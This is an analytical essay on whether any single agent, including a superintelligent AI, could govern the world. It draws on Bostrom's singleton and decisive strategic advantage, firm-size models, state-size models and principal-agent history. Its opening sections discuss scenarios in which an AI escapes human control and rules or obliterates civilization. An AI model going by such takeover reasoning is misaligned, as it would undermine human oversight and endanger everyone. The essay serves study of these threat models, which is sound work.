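# Economic and historical arguments that no single agent can govern the whole world

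## What it would mean for one agent to govern the world

Some accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe end with a single system in control of the world. Sceptics answer that no single agent, human or artificial, could have such control, and their reasons come mostly from economics and history. Large organizations lose control of their parts, central planners lack local knowledge, orders take time to arrive, subordinates pursue their own goals, and great empires have collapsed. Many of these arguments are older than computers and were first made about kings, generals and ministries, so it is unclear how well they apply to a machine.

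Both sides have recent defenders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy. They add that if the AI escaped human control, it might itself become the "hierarch". Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, instead call the old picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" and expect AI to be plural and social. Their forecast is about the form AI will take, and it leaves open whether one agent could rule if one did pull ahead.

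*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) raises the more direct objection that virtually every system with rigid top-down control creates pressure to challenge, destabilize or redistribute that control. It bases this partly on biology, where intelligence and control are decentralized even within one organism. But an animal with a decentralized nervous system still acts as one animal, so the biology is stronger evidence against rigid command than against a single agent.

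### The singleton

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) supplied the term used in most of this debate. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop anything, inside or outside its domain, from threatening its survival or its position at the top. It also has effective control over the most important matters there, such as taxation and who gets which territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach.

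The definition doesn't specify what kind of thing the agency is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It could even be a moral code. Bostrom imagines one whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate action across all of society, it counts as the single agency, even without a central ruler. Arguments about overburdened rulers mostly don't apply to this case, because the members enforce the code themselves.

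A singleton also does not have to manage much. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singleton* raises a darker possibility, that a singleton might obliterate the civilization it takes over. It would then have no population to tax, inform or keep loyal.

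Bostrom anticipated the objection from bureaucracy and granted part of it. He writes that some singletons would suffer substantially from extra layers of administration and the resulting inefficiency. Whether these losses outweigh the gains from worldwide coordination depends on the singleton's structure and technology, and on how severe the problems are that only a singleton can solve. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, lack of imagination and a tendency to micromanage. The warning is correct, since the definition of a singleton doesn't entail those faults, but it isn't evidence that a real singleton would avoid them. Anyone who predicts a particular singleton still has to explain how it would be organized and why that organization would work better than a large human bureaucracy.

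He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because political units have tended to grow over history. He expects better surveillance, lie detection and communication to help one form, and wider use of cryptography to hinder singletons that rely on strong central control.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A singleton could come about by agreement, but in the AI scenarios one project usually pulls far ahead of the rest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely (as given in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the book). Whether a lead is sufficient depends on the circumstances. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have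 let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

The standard example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, describes two courses that people discussed at the time. The United States could have threatened the Soviet Union and struck first if necessary, or it could have used the monopoly to set up a world government. The lead may not have been decisive. In the discussion below Grace's guide, one reader objected that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–42, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

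The United States never struck first, but in 1946 it tried a mild version of the second course with the Baruch Plan, which would have temporarily handed its nuclear capacity to a United Nations agency. The plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western side could easily outvote him. Dialogue Review gives three reasons why human powers do not fully exploit such a lead: they will not stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, their leaders fear factions on their own side, and the losses in lives, money and public support would be enormous. An AI might gamble more readily, and it would have no internal factions to fear because it is "a coherent single entity".

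That last phrase assumes away what many sceptics regard as the main obstacle. Economists call it the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a subordinate with different goals and private information to do what the superior wants. The owner of a shop has this problem with a cashier who can pocket money unseen. The problem would go away if the cashier wanted only what the owner wants, or if the owner could see every sale and so easily punish theft. An AI that ruled the world would have to work through a great many copies of itself, machines or people. Calling it a single entity does not show that all of them would share its goals, or that it could see what each was doing.

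Some researchers doubt that a single agent could gain a decisive lead in the first place. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's guide, observes that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thinks conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise. Grace adds that all the running copies of an AI could together be more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because the copies might work for different owners. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect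 a nuclear deterrent. The economic and historical arguments matter most if all these doubts are wrong, because otherwise no agent would be in a position to try to govern the world.

### Three meanings of "govern"

People who disagree about whether one agent could govern the world often mean different things by "govern." Some mean dominating the world, which is being able to stop anyone from threatening or displacing the ruler, whatever else people do. Others mean administering it, which is directing what people, firms and territories do from day to day. A ruler may also want to stay in power permanently, whether it dominates or administers.

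One of Bostrom's two conditions for a singleton, the power to prevent threats, is domination. The other, control over major features of the domain, requires somewhat more than domination but much less than administration. A government can set taxes and borders without deciding how much bread each town bakes. Bostrom treats permanence as a further possibility, writing that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. But his definition nearly includes permanence already, since an agency that could prevent *any* threat to its supremacy would fall only by accident or by choice.

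An agent could dominate the world without administering much of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a plan in which the holder of a decisive advantage forcibly stops all other AI programmes. It also describes a related proposal that pairs a ban on proliferation with a guarantee of noninterference in other parties' affairs and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The leader in such an arrangement would have the large task of finding and shutting down rival projects everywhere, but it would not need to run everyday services such as railways. How little control might suffice matters because most of the evidence about the limits of large organizations concerns administration.

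Sceptics also differ in how much they claim. Some may hold that no agent, however capable, could rule the world. Others may hold only that ruling it would take more resources than it is worth, so a sensible agent would not try, or that world rule could happen but would not last. These claims need different evidence. The fall of past empires supports the claim that world rule would be unstable, but those empires did rule vast territories, often for generations. Evidence about the resources needed applies to agents that weigh spending against returns roughly as firms do, and an AI that cared about its own security above everything else might spend an amount that would ruin a company. The significance of instability depends on how long the rule lasts. If a world ruler lost control after fifty years, the sceptic would be right that the rule was unstable, but fifty years is long enough to do permanent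 harm.

### The common form of the arguments

Different as they are, most of the sceptical arguments share a structure:

1. Control over people or territory requires some resource, such as information, attention, time, money or loyal officers.
2. The need for that resource grows faster than the territory does.
3. The need outruns the supply at some point short of the whole world.
4. Therefore no single agent can rule the world.

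It is easy to slide from the second step to the third, and a little algebra shows why one should not. Suppose that a domain of size *n* supplies *s* × *n* units of the resource, and that controlling it takes *c* × *n*^*a* units, where *a* is greater than 1. The need then grows faster than the domain, just as the sceptic says, and the ruler runs short beyond the size

N = (s/c)^(1/(a − 1)).

If a more capable ruler gets ten times as much control out of each unit, *s/c* rises tenfold. When *a* is 2, the limit also rises tenfold, so an empire that could hold fifty million people can now hold five hundred million. When *a* is 1.5, the limit rises a hundredfold, to five billion, which is still below the Earth's population of about eight billion. When *a* is 1.2, it rises 100,000-fold, to five trillion, far more than the Earth's population. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that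 a sceptic has to establish how much harder control gets with size, and for what kind of ruler, as well as that it gets harder.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The resource may be unnecessary for the kind of rule in question, because stopping a rival from building weapons does not require knowing what every bakery needs. The need for the resource may also stop growing faster than the territory. The last step to world rule differs from the earlier ones because an empire with neighbours must guard its frontiers against them, whereas a ruler of the entire world has no foreign frontier, though it may still face rebellion. Extrapolating from ever larger empires could therefore mislead about that step. Finally, the limit may be real but lie beyond eight billion people, which is too high to prevent world rule.

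Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may be too strong. A ruler who runs short of loyal officers might get by with bad ones, which would make world rule expensive, or live off reserves for several decades, which would make it temporary. The shortage would make world rule impossible only if it stopped the ruler's orders from having any effect.

### Hume and Kant on large empires

Arguments of this kind were in print by the eighteenth century. *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, describes two checks on a would-be universal ruler. The external check is that other states unite against him. Hume writes that every leading power among the Greek city-states was sure to meet a confederacy against it, often one that included its former friends. He acknowledges that Rome was the great exception. The Romans never met such a general alliance, and subdued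 their neighbours one after another until they ruled "the whole known world". Hume thought a simple treaty between Carthage and the Numidian king Massinissa would have kept them out of Africa. So on Hume's own evidence the external check is unreliable, because it works only if the threatened states see the danger and act together.

Hume describes the other check, which is internal, in the essay's last paragraph. As a monarchy expands, its wars move far from the capital and concern only a small part of the state. The old nobility are attached to the sovereign, but they live at court and refuse postings to remote frontiers, far from their pleasures and fortunes. The sovereign must therefore rely on foreign mercenaries, who have no such attachment and will turn against him for pay and plunder. Hume concludes that such monarchies can never last very long.

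This is effectively a principal-agent argument, and it fits the common form well. The scarce resource is loyal officers willing to serve far away, and expansion increases the need for them while potential recruits stay at court. The conclusion is that enormous monarchies do not last, which is weaker than saying that nobody can create one. Hume offers little evidence, however. He cites the fate of the Roman emperors and then imagines what would happen if the French Bourbons had to garrison Hungary or Lithuania. Rome is also weak evidence for a *quick* downfall, since its emperors ruled for centuries. And the mechanism depends on particular human tastes. It would not apply to officers who were as loyal on the frontier as at court, as defenders of the AI scenario expect a superintelligence's copies to be.

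Immanuel Kant reached a similar conclusion in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred many separate states, even at the risk of war, to their fusion under one power that had outgrown the rest. He argued that "laws progressively lose their vigor" as the range of government expands, and that a soulless despotism follows, which finally decays into anarchy (translation quoted in Fang, 2024, *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*). Fang explains that the "universal monarchy" Kant feared meant, in the usage of the time, a supreme power that could intervene coercively in the affairs of all states, whether or not it had a monarch. That definition is close to Bostrom's concept of a singleton.

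In this passage, Kant asserts that laws weaken with distance but does not say how quickly or why. Fang cites critics who attribute the claim to limited historical experience, and in 1795 no order could cross a continent much faster than a horse. Fang separates the claim that a world state would be too large to govern from what he takes to be Kant's real objection, that a world state would be undesirable even if it were possible. It would be in greater danger of despotism than an ordinary state, because its affairs would be too remote from people's lives to hold their interest, and its rulers, with no foreign rivals to fear, would face no outside pressure to leave their subjects free.

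The absence of rivals could also help such a state last, which counts against Kant's prediction of anarchy. Bostrom notes that in a world of many countries, competitors overtake a badly run country, neighbours may invade it, some of its people leave, and those who stay can see a better example abroad. None of this would happen to a bad singleton. If outside pressure did much to bring down past despotisms, a despotism with nothing outside it could govern badly for a very long time.

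## Why firms and states stop growing

Inside a firm, people mostly do what a manager tells them, while firms deal with one another through markets. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why both arrangements exist. He wanted to know why anyone needs managers if prices can coordinate production, and why markets remain if managers can coordinate it more cheaply. As he put it, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" This resembles the question of whether one agent could govern the world, since one big firm would be a single agent in command of the economy.

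Coase answered that buying on the market and managing work inside a firm both have costs. A buyer in a market has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of those contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to take orders within certain limits. But Coase expected the costs of managing to rise with the size of the firm. The person in charge finds each additional transaction harder to organize, makes more mistakes about where resources would be most useful, and may have to pay more for labour and other inputs. These costs rise further when the firm's transactions are spread over a wide area, when they differ from one another, and when prices are likely to change. The firm stops growing when managing one more transaction costs as much as buying the same thing on the market or leaving it to another firm.

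Coase saw that markets could survive in a world with only one firm. Some work might always be cheaper to buy on the market than to manage within a firm, but a single firm could still run everything that did need managing. The comparison between firms and rulers is loose, because an inefficient firm loses business to its competitors and a world ruler would have no competitors. Coase also remarks that firms arise voluntarily because they are efficient, whereas a state imposes its plans on industry.

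Better technology could make firms larger or smaller. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms, because they made distant work cheaper to manage. He added in a footnote that such an invention would shrink firms if it cut the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing. AI could also have either effect, because it could make both managing and trading cheaper.

### Control loss

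Coase did not explain in detail why management gets harder with size. Oliver Williamson proposed and modeled a mechanism in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) restates his model in full. Williamson began with experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a picture along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. When eighteen people drew an owl, each copying the previous person's sketch, the last drawing was recognizably a cat.

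A hierarchy passes reports up and instructions down through a chain of people, and the messages can be distorted at each step. The chief's attention is also limited, so the chief knows less about each part of the organization as it grows. Williamson called the combined effect control loss. It occurs even when subordinates share their superiors' goals, and it gets worse when they have goals of their own.

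The model uses these symbols:

- *n* is the number of levels, with one person at the top.
- *s* is the span of control, the number of people each superior directs.
- *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, between 0 and 1.
- *w0* is the wage of a production worker at the bottom.
- *b* is the ratio of wages at one level to wages at the level below, and is greater than 1.
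- *P* is the price of a unit of output.
- *r* is the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit.

The bottom level has *s*^(*n* − 1) workers. The fraction *a* applies afresh at every step down, so only *a*^(*n* − 1) of what the top intends happens at the bottom. If a perfectly directed worker makes one unit, the firm makes (*as*)^(*n* − 1) units. The bottom level costs *w0* × *s*^(*n* − 1) in wages, and each level above it costs *b*/*s* times as much as the one below. Adding up the levels gives a wage bill of very nearly *w0* × *s*^*n*/(*s* − *b*), so

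net revenue = (P − r)(as)^(n − 1) − w0 s^n/(s − b).

An extra level multiplies the wage bill by *s* but output only by *as*. Sooner or later wages catch up. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives the most profitable number of levels:

n* = 1 + (1/ln a)[ln(w0/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − b)) + ln(ln s/ln(as))].

Suppose each superior directs ten people, each level earns 1.5 times as much as the one below, and a production worker's wage is 0.3 times the margin per unit, *P* − *r*. The best size then depends on *a* as follows, with the number of levels rounded to a whole number.

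| *a* | Best number of levels | Workers at the bottom | Share of the top's intentions carried out there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 10,000 | 41% |
| 0.85 | 7 | 1 million | 38% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 billion | 39% |
| 0.99 | 104 | 10^103 | 36% |

Ten levels mean a billion workers, and an eleventh would require ten billion, more than the Earth's population. An *a* of about 0.905 is enough to make eleven levels the best number. On these figures, raising *a* by less than six percentage points moves the optimum from a company with a million workers to a firm that employs everyone alive. If the wage is 0.6 of the margin instead of 0.3, the optimum at *a* = 0.9 falls from ten levels to four, and a world-sized firm needs an *a* of about 0.967. But for any such set of wages and prices at which a firm is worth running, some value of *a* below 1 makes the optimal firm larger than the human population.

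A sceptic who relies on control loss therefore has to argue that *a* would stay low. Williamson's basic model holds *a* constant, but Coase's point about dissimilar work suggests that it might fall as an organization takes on more kinds of activity. Defenders of the AI scenario would reply that copies of one AI at every level could raise *a* well above what people achieve.

The limit is on profit, not output. With *a* at 0.9, an eleventh level would raise output from about 387 million units to 3.49 billion, but it would also raise the wage bill, measured in the same units, from 353 million to 3.53 billion, turning a profit into a loss. A ruler who didn't care about profit could accept some loss but would need outside income to cover it, and an organization that employs everyone has none. It would have to spend less on its workers, which it could do through coercion or by using cheap machines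 as workers, since a machine costs only what it takes to build and run.

### Objections to the model

Williamson's basic model takes *a* as given. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) instead treated it as the effort employees choose to make, which depends on how their superiors supervise them. They found that the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, but that loss of control may limit its size if they can.

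Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, which they say *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Camacho and White, 1981) refuted mathematically. Their own objection is that making subordinates work hard isn't enough to control them, because someone who works hard at a misunderstood order is still not doing what the superior wanted. This is a good objection, since surprise inspections deter laziness but don't prevent misunderstanding.

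Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are less convincing when they reply to Marris and Mueller (1980), in whose model organizations can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency because monitoring corrects errors. They argue that no copy can be more faithful than its original. But an order only has to arrive intact. To make sure it does, the subordinate can repeat it back, or head office can send the same written text to every level at once. Computers routinely pass files along chains far longer than any hierarchy without changing a character. Reliable copying doesn't eliminate control loss, because people can misread a perfect text and nobody at the top can read every report, but it makes the problem smaller than Bartlett's owl suggests for any organization that writes things down.

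The same paper goes further than Williamson and argues that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even with honest, obedient staff and a stable environment. In its simulation, a superior gives orders and asks a subordinate for information. The orders and the answers get slightly garbled, and what the superior already knows limits the quality of her next questions. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods each. It also collapsed in the other two when the runs were longer.

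The result depends heavily on one assumption. In an earlier version, the quality of the subordinate's answers was proportional to that of the questions, and control varied but never collapsed. Collapse appeared only after the modellers raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, so that poor questions brought disproportionately poor answers. They justify the change with experiments in which people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. That is reasonable, but the experiments don't establish the exponent or show that real superiors have no other way to notice that something is wrong. The paper allows that additional sources and cross-checks could postpone collapse, and it doesn't estimate for how long, so its claim is compatible with a world ruler losing control after ten years or after ten thousand.

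Their examples are more useful than the simulation because they show that an organization can lose control of one thing while keeping control of another. In the 1980s, one of the researchers came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone whose foreign experts had no transport because the local government had not supplied it. Two or three years later they were still there, doing almost nothing, though the project's budget was probably in perfect order. The oil company BP tracked its money well in the 2000s but knew too little about the safety of its operations, and it suffered disasters at its Texas refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon rig. A ruler could likewise dominate the world while failing to administer it.

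### Why a large firm cannot copy small ones

Williamson later posed a puzzle about firm size that is separate from the problem of garbled messages. If a large company bought a hundred small ones and let them carry on as before, with head office stepping in only where it could improve on what they were doing, the combined firm should never do worse than the separate firms did, and should sometimes do better. Nothing should then stop it from buying up the rest of the economy.

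According to the summary in *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997), his answer is that the small firms cannot carry on exactly as before. The owner of a small business keeps its profits, whereas the manager of a division gets a salary and perhaps a bonus. If the company tries to imitate the market with very large bonuses, it has to pay for them and accept the side effects: the prices at which divisions sell to each other stop reflecting real costs, equipment is underused, and research becomes less productive. Head office also finds it hard not to interfere. It tries to manage things that nobody can manage, forgives mistakes that would hurt a firm in the market, and lets politics influence its decisions.

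A singleton that enforces only a few background conditions, as Bostrom describes, would follow much the same policy, and Williamson's answer suggests that this would have drawbacks. Owners who knew that the singleton could take their gains at any time would have less reason to invest, and the singleton might misuse its power to interfere. These problems would make the economy less productive, but they would not make the singleton any easier to overthrow.

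### Evidence from large manufacturers

Stable industrial concentration is some evidence that large firms have disadvantages. Canbäck reports that the 117 largest industrial firms in the United States held 45% of their sector in 1931, 1960 and 1994. If size were purely an advantage, that share should have kept rising. But the number of firms didn't keep growing with the economy either, as it would have if firms had a fixed best size. The largest firms grew roughly in step with the economy, so the limit on their size has risen over time.

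In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (2004) tested the causes on 784 American manufacturers with annual sales above $500 million. Williamson had named four: distorted communication, managers insulated from outside pressure, alienated employees, and weak incentives. These are hard to observe, so Canbäck used stand-ins, such as the number of levels in the hierarchy, and estimated how each was related to growth and profitability. The figures below show how many standard deviations the outcome changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation.

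| Cause | Stand-in | Growth | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted communication | Number of levels | +0.09 | −0.16 |
| Insulated managers | Age of the company, tenure of its officers | −0.61 | −0.47 |
| Alienated employees | Labour cost per employee | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | −0.06 | −0.37 |

Insulated managers had the largest effect, mainly on growth. Canbäck called the result inconclusive for only one of the four factors, distorted communication, which is the closest to Williamson's control loss. If distorted communication had no effect, results at least this strong would still occur about 21% of the time. Economies of scale raised profitability (+0.48) and offset much of the damage.

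This is weak evidence against control loss, because firms choose how many levels to have. If each firm stops adding levels when another would lose money, firms with many levels will look about as profitable as firms with few, even if control loss is what stopped them. Canbäck also had the number of levels for only 386 of the firms. The sample also couldn't show what happens far beyond existing sizes. Canbäck writes that no American business then had more than ten levels or a million employees, though Walmart has since passed two million. The study does support the view that large firms suffer from entrenched managers and poor incentives, which depend more on how people behave than on how control loss adds up across many levels.

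### The size of states

States also have to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of size. Much of what a government provides, such as courts, defence or a currency, has a large fixed cost, which is lower per person in a bigger population. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, notes that if this were the only consideration, a single world government would be the most efficient arrangement. But people want different things from a government. Everyone in a state has to live under the same basic laws and foreign policy, and the more varied the population, the more people will dislike those laws and policies.

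Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, turned this trade-off into a model. People are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and a person's position stands both for where they live and for what they want from government. *N* states of equal length divide the line, each with a government in the middle. Each government costs *k* to run. A person whose preferences match the government's exactly gets a benefit *g* from it, and this benefit shrinks with distance at a rate *a* (unrelated to Williamson's *a*). In a state of length 1/*N* the average distance from the government is 1/(4*N*), so the total cost of having *N* states is

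Nk + ga/(4N).

The first term is the cost of running the governments, and the second is what people lose by living under a government that doesn't suit them. The sum is lowest when *N* = √(*ga*/4*k*). Since *N* has to be a whole number, one state is cheapest when it costs less than two, which is when *k* + *ga*/4 < 2*k* + *ga*/8, or *ga* < 8*k*. If *ga* is 4*k*, for example, a world state costs 2*k* and two states cost 2.5*k* in total. If *ga* is 32*k*, a world state costs 9*k*, while three states, the best number, cost about 5.7*k* in total. Whether a world state is efficient depends on how much people's wishes differ compared with the cost of duplicating governments.

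When people can vote on borders, the model gives √(*ga*/2*k*) states, about 41% more than the efficient number, but this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, replaced the even spread of people with other distributions and found that the original behaviour was "the exception, not the rule". An Independent Institute review of Alesina and Spolaore's later book points out that the result can reverse if the harm from distance rises more steeply, because a small minority at the edge then suffers badly but lacks the votes to leave. These criticisms affect how many states democracy would produce, but not the basic trade-off between fixed costs and differing wishes.

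A more serious difficulty for the sceptic is that the second term, *ga*/(4*N*), is a loss to the subjects. It matters to a planner who cares about their welfare, or to voters who can secede, but an indifferent ruler doesn't bear it directly. Economists call rulers who set borders to maximize what they can extract Leviathans. Suppose a Leviathan takes as much tax as it can while keeping a fraction *d* of the people in each state content enough not to rebel. It then needs to satisfy only the most distant person within that fraction, who lives *d*/(2*N*) from the government. The cost to be minimized becomes *Nk* + *gad*/(2*N*), and one state is best when *gad* < 4*k*. If half the people have to be content, this is the same condition as before. If only one in a hundred does, people's wishes can differ fifty times as much before a single state stops being the best choice.

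So differences among subjects limit an indifferent ruler only to the extent that subjects can respond, for example by rebelling, refusing to pay taxes or working badly. Subjects do sometimes rebel. Spolaore cites research which found that African ethnic groups split between countries by colonial borders have suffered longer and more devastating civil wars. A ruler can also reduce discontent by imposing fewer common policies, since in this model people lose only from the policies they have to share.

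Defence is one of the largest economies of scale. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, observes that a greater risk of war with outsiders favours large states, while freer trade favours small ones, because a small country can then reach a large market without ruling it. A world state would remove foreign threats and so weaken one of the reasons for its regions to stay together. Leaving might still be expensive, since regions that broke away would have to defend themselves against one another. Alesina and Spolaore argue in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* that smaller countries may face more regional conflicts and higher defence costs per person. An indifferent ruler could also forbid secession, but would need police and soldiers willing to enforce the ban.

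## Why rulers lose control of their subordinates

No ruler can collect every tax or arrest every rebel in person. Officials, police and soldiers do most of the ruling, and they have interests of their own. They can also turn their power against the ruler, as a general does when he leads a revolt instead of putting it down. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to persuade his own guards. He had no stronger force to use against them.

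Unlike Williamson's garbled messages, this problem arises with subordinates who understand their orders perfectly well and have reasons to do something else.

### Dependence on supporters

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, starts from the fact that every leader needs some people's support to stay in office. The book calls these people the winning coalition. They come from a larger group, the selectorate, which is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. In a democracy the winning coalition may be nearly half the voters, and in a military regime it may be a few dozen officers. When the coalition is small, a leader can keep its support more cheaply by giving its members money and jobs than by governing well, which benefits everyone.

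A ruler who needs a coalition can still be secure, because supporters who defect to a challenger may be replaced once the challenger takes power. Suppose that a leader needs 1,000 supporters and that a new leader would pick them at random from everyone eligible. A defector would have a one in 1,000 chance of keeping a place if a million people were eligible, but a one in two chance if only 2,000 were. Supporters drawn from the larger pool risk much more by defecting, so they will stay loyal for smaller rewards. The theory therefore predicts that rulers who need few supporters and can easily replace them will last a long time.

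A would-be world ruler would therefore have to share the spoils and avoid offending certain people. A sceptic would also have to show that the cost of support grows faster than the territory, which the theory does not imply.

### Loyal aides and able ones

Close aides are harder to replace than ordinary supporters and better placed to betray the ruler. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A vizier, or chief minister, who is good at judging plots can warn the ruler about the serious ones, but can also use that skill to decide which plots are worth joining.

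In a simplified version with invented numbers, someone plots against the ruler every year. The plot has a 30% chance of being strong, and otherwise it is weak and certain to fail. A strong plot succeeds unless the vizier recognizes it and warns the ruler. The vizier earns 1 by staying loyal, 2 by joining a plot that succeeds, and nothing by joining one that fails.

A mediocre vizier judges plots correctly 60% of the time. When such a vizier thinks a plot is strong, the chance that it really is strong is

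(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 39%.

Joining would pay a mediocre vizier 0.78 on average, which is less than 1, so the vizier stays loyal. The ruler falls only when the vizier misses a strong plot, which happens in 12% of years. When a plot looks strong to an able vizier, who is right 90% of the time, there is a 79% chance that it is. Joining then pays 1.59 on average, so the able vizier joins. Every strong plot now succeeds, so the ruler falls in 30% of years. If the able vizier stayed loyal, the risk would be only 3%, but the ruler can't count on that loyalty and is safer with the mediocre vizier.

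With these payoffs, a vizier stays loyal only if their judgement is no more accurate than one minus the chance of a strong plot. A ruler who faces strong plots 30% of the time can trust an aide who is right at most 70% of the time. If strong plots occur 40% of the time, the limit falls to 60%. This matches the paper's conclusion that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most likely to choose mediocre aides.

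The ruler could instead pay more, or punish failed traitors. The punishment has to be harsher to deter viziers who are better at judging which plots will succeed. It has to be as bad as losing about three times the loyal vizier's pay to deter a vizier who is right 90% of the time, and 41 times that pay for one who is right 99% of the time.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the original a "toy model", one that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. Later models change what tempts a subordinate to betray the ruler. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) considers what subordinates could expect if the dictator fell. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a version in which the aide can attempt a coup to replace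 the ruler.

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin argue that the problem is self-reinforcing. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator, but a dictator who has jailed and killed opponents has more to fear from losing office. He then puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence when choosing subordinates, and makes worse decisions as a result. One of their examples is Mao's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced collectivization and industrialization that began in 1958. It caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, yet Mao was still China's leader when he died in 1976.

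### Who watches the watchers

A ruler who distrusts officials can send inspectors, but inspectors can take bribes too, so someone has to inspect them. Sng (2014), in *Size and dynastic decline*, studies this problem in China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). Sng points out that supervision in a dictatorship can only come from above, so the ruler must also watch every new agency created to watch the old ones. In other states, some supervision can come from below.

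The Qing emperors monitored their officials through the Censorate, which the Qianlong emperor called the court's "eyes and ears". It had 56 censors attached to the provinces, and China had about 1,500 county magistrates, so there was one censor for every 27 magistrates. The censors kept in touch with the gentry, the holders of official degrees, who with their families made up about 1.3% of the population. Magistrates therefore took care not to offend the gentry, and extorted money from people whose complaints would never reach Beijing.

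A ruler can avoid an endless chain of inspectors by setting two agencies to watch each other and rewarding either one for exposing the other. This works as long as they don't agree to share the proceeds. The Qing also moved officials every three to five years and barred them from serving in their home counties, which made collusion harder but left officials knowing less about the places they governed. Such measures make control more expensive and less complete, but not impossible.

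### Corruption and distance in Qing China

Sng argues that rulers have less control over their officials in larger countries, because distant officials are harder to monitor and local conditions differ more. If a magistrate in a remote province charges an unusual fee, the court can't easily tell whether he is adjusting to local costs or stealing.

In the model, an official adds a private surcharge *e* to the tax on peasants whose total income is *Y*. The chance of detection, *q*(*e*), rises ever faster as the surcharge grows, and a detected official suffers a punishment *U*. The official chooses *e* to maximize *eY* − *q*(*e*)*U*, and so raises the surcharge until

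Y = q′(e)U.

If the court is poorly informed, *q* rises slowly and the official can take more. Peasants revolt if the tax and the surcharge together exceed a fraction *r* of their income. The ruler can therefore charge at most *r* − *e*, and must give up one coin of tax for each extra coin that officials extort.

Suppose that peasants revolt above 30%, and that *q* rises with the square of the surcharge, but only a quarter as fast in the far province. The surcharge is then proportional to income, and four times as high in the far province.

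| | Surcharge | Tax rate | Revenue when income is 100 | Revenue when income is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the capital | 5% | 25% | 25 | 28.8 |
| Far from the capital | 20% | 10% | 10 | 7.2 |

Peasants pay 30% both near the capital and far from it. When income grows by a fifth, the surcharges rise to 6% near the capital and 24% far away, because there is more to steal. As a result, the ruler gains from growth near the capital but loses from growth far away.

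Paying officials enough to keep them honest would be costly. Sng describes an official who could extort $1,000 with a one-in-five chance of getting caught. If the only penalty is losing both the salary and the extorted money, honesty pays better only when the salary exceeds $4,000, so letting the official steal would be cheaper. Harsher punishment would make honest officials refuse to serve, because a poorly informed court will sometimes punish them too.

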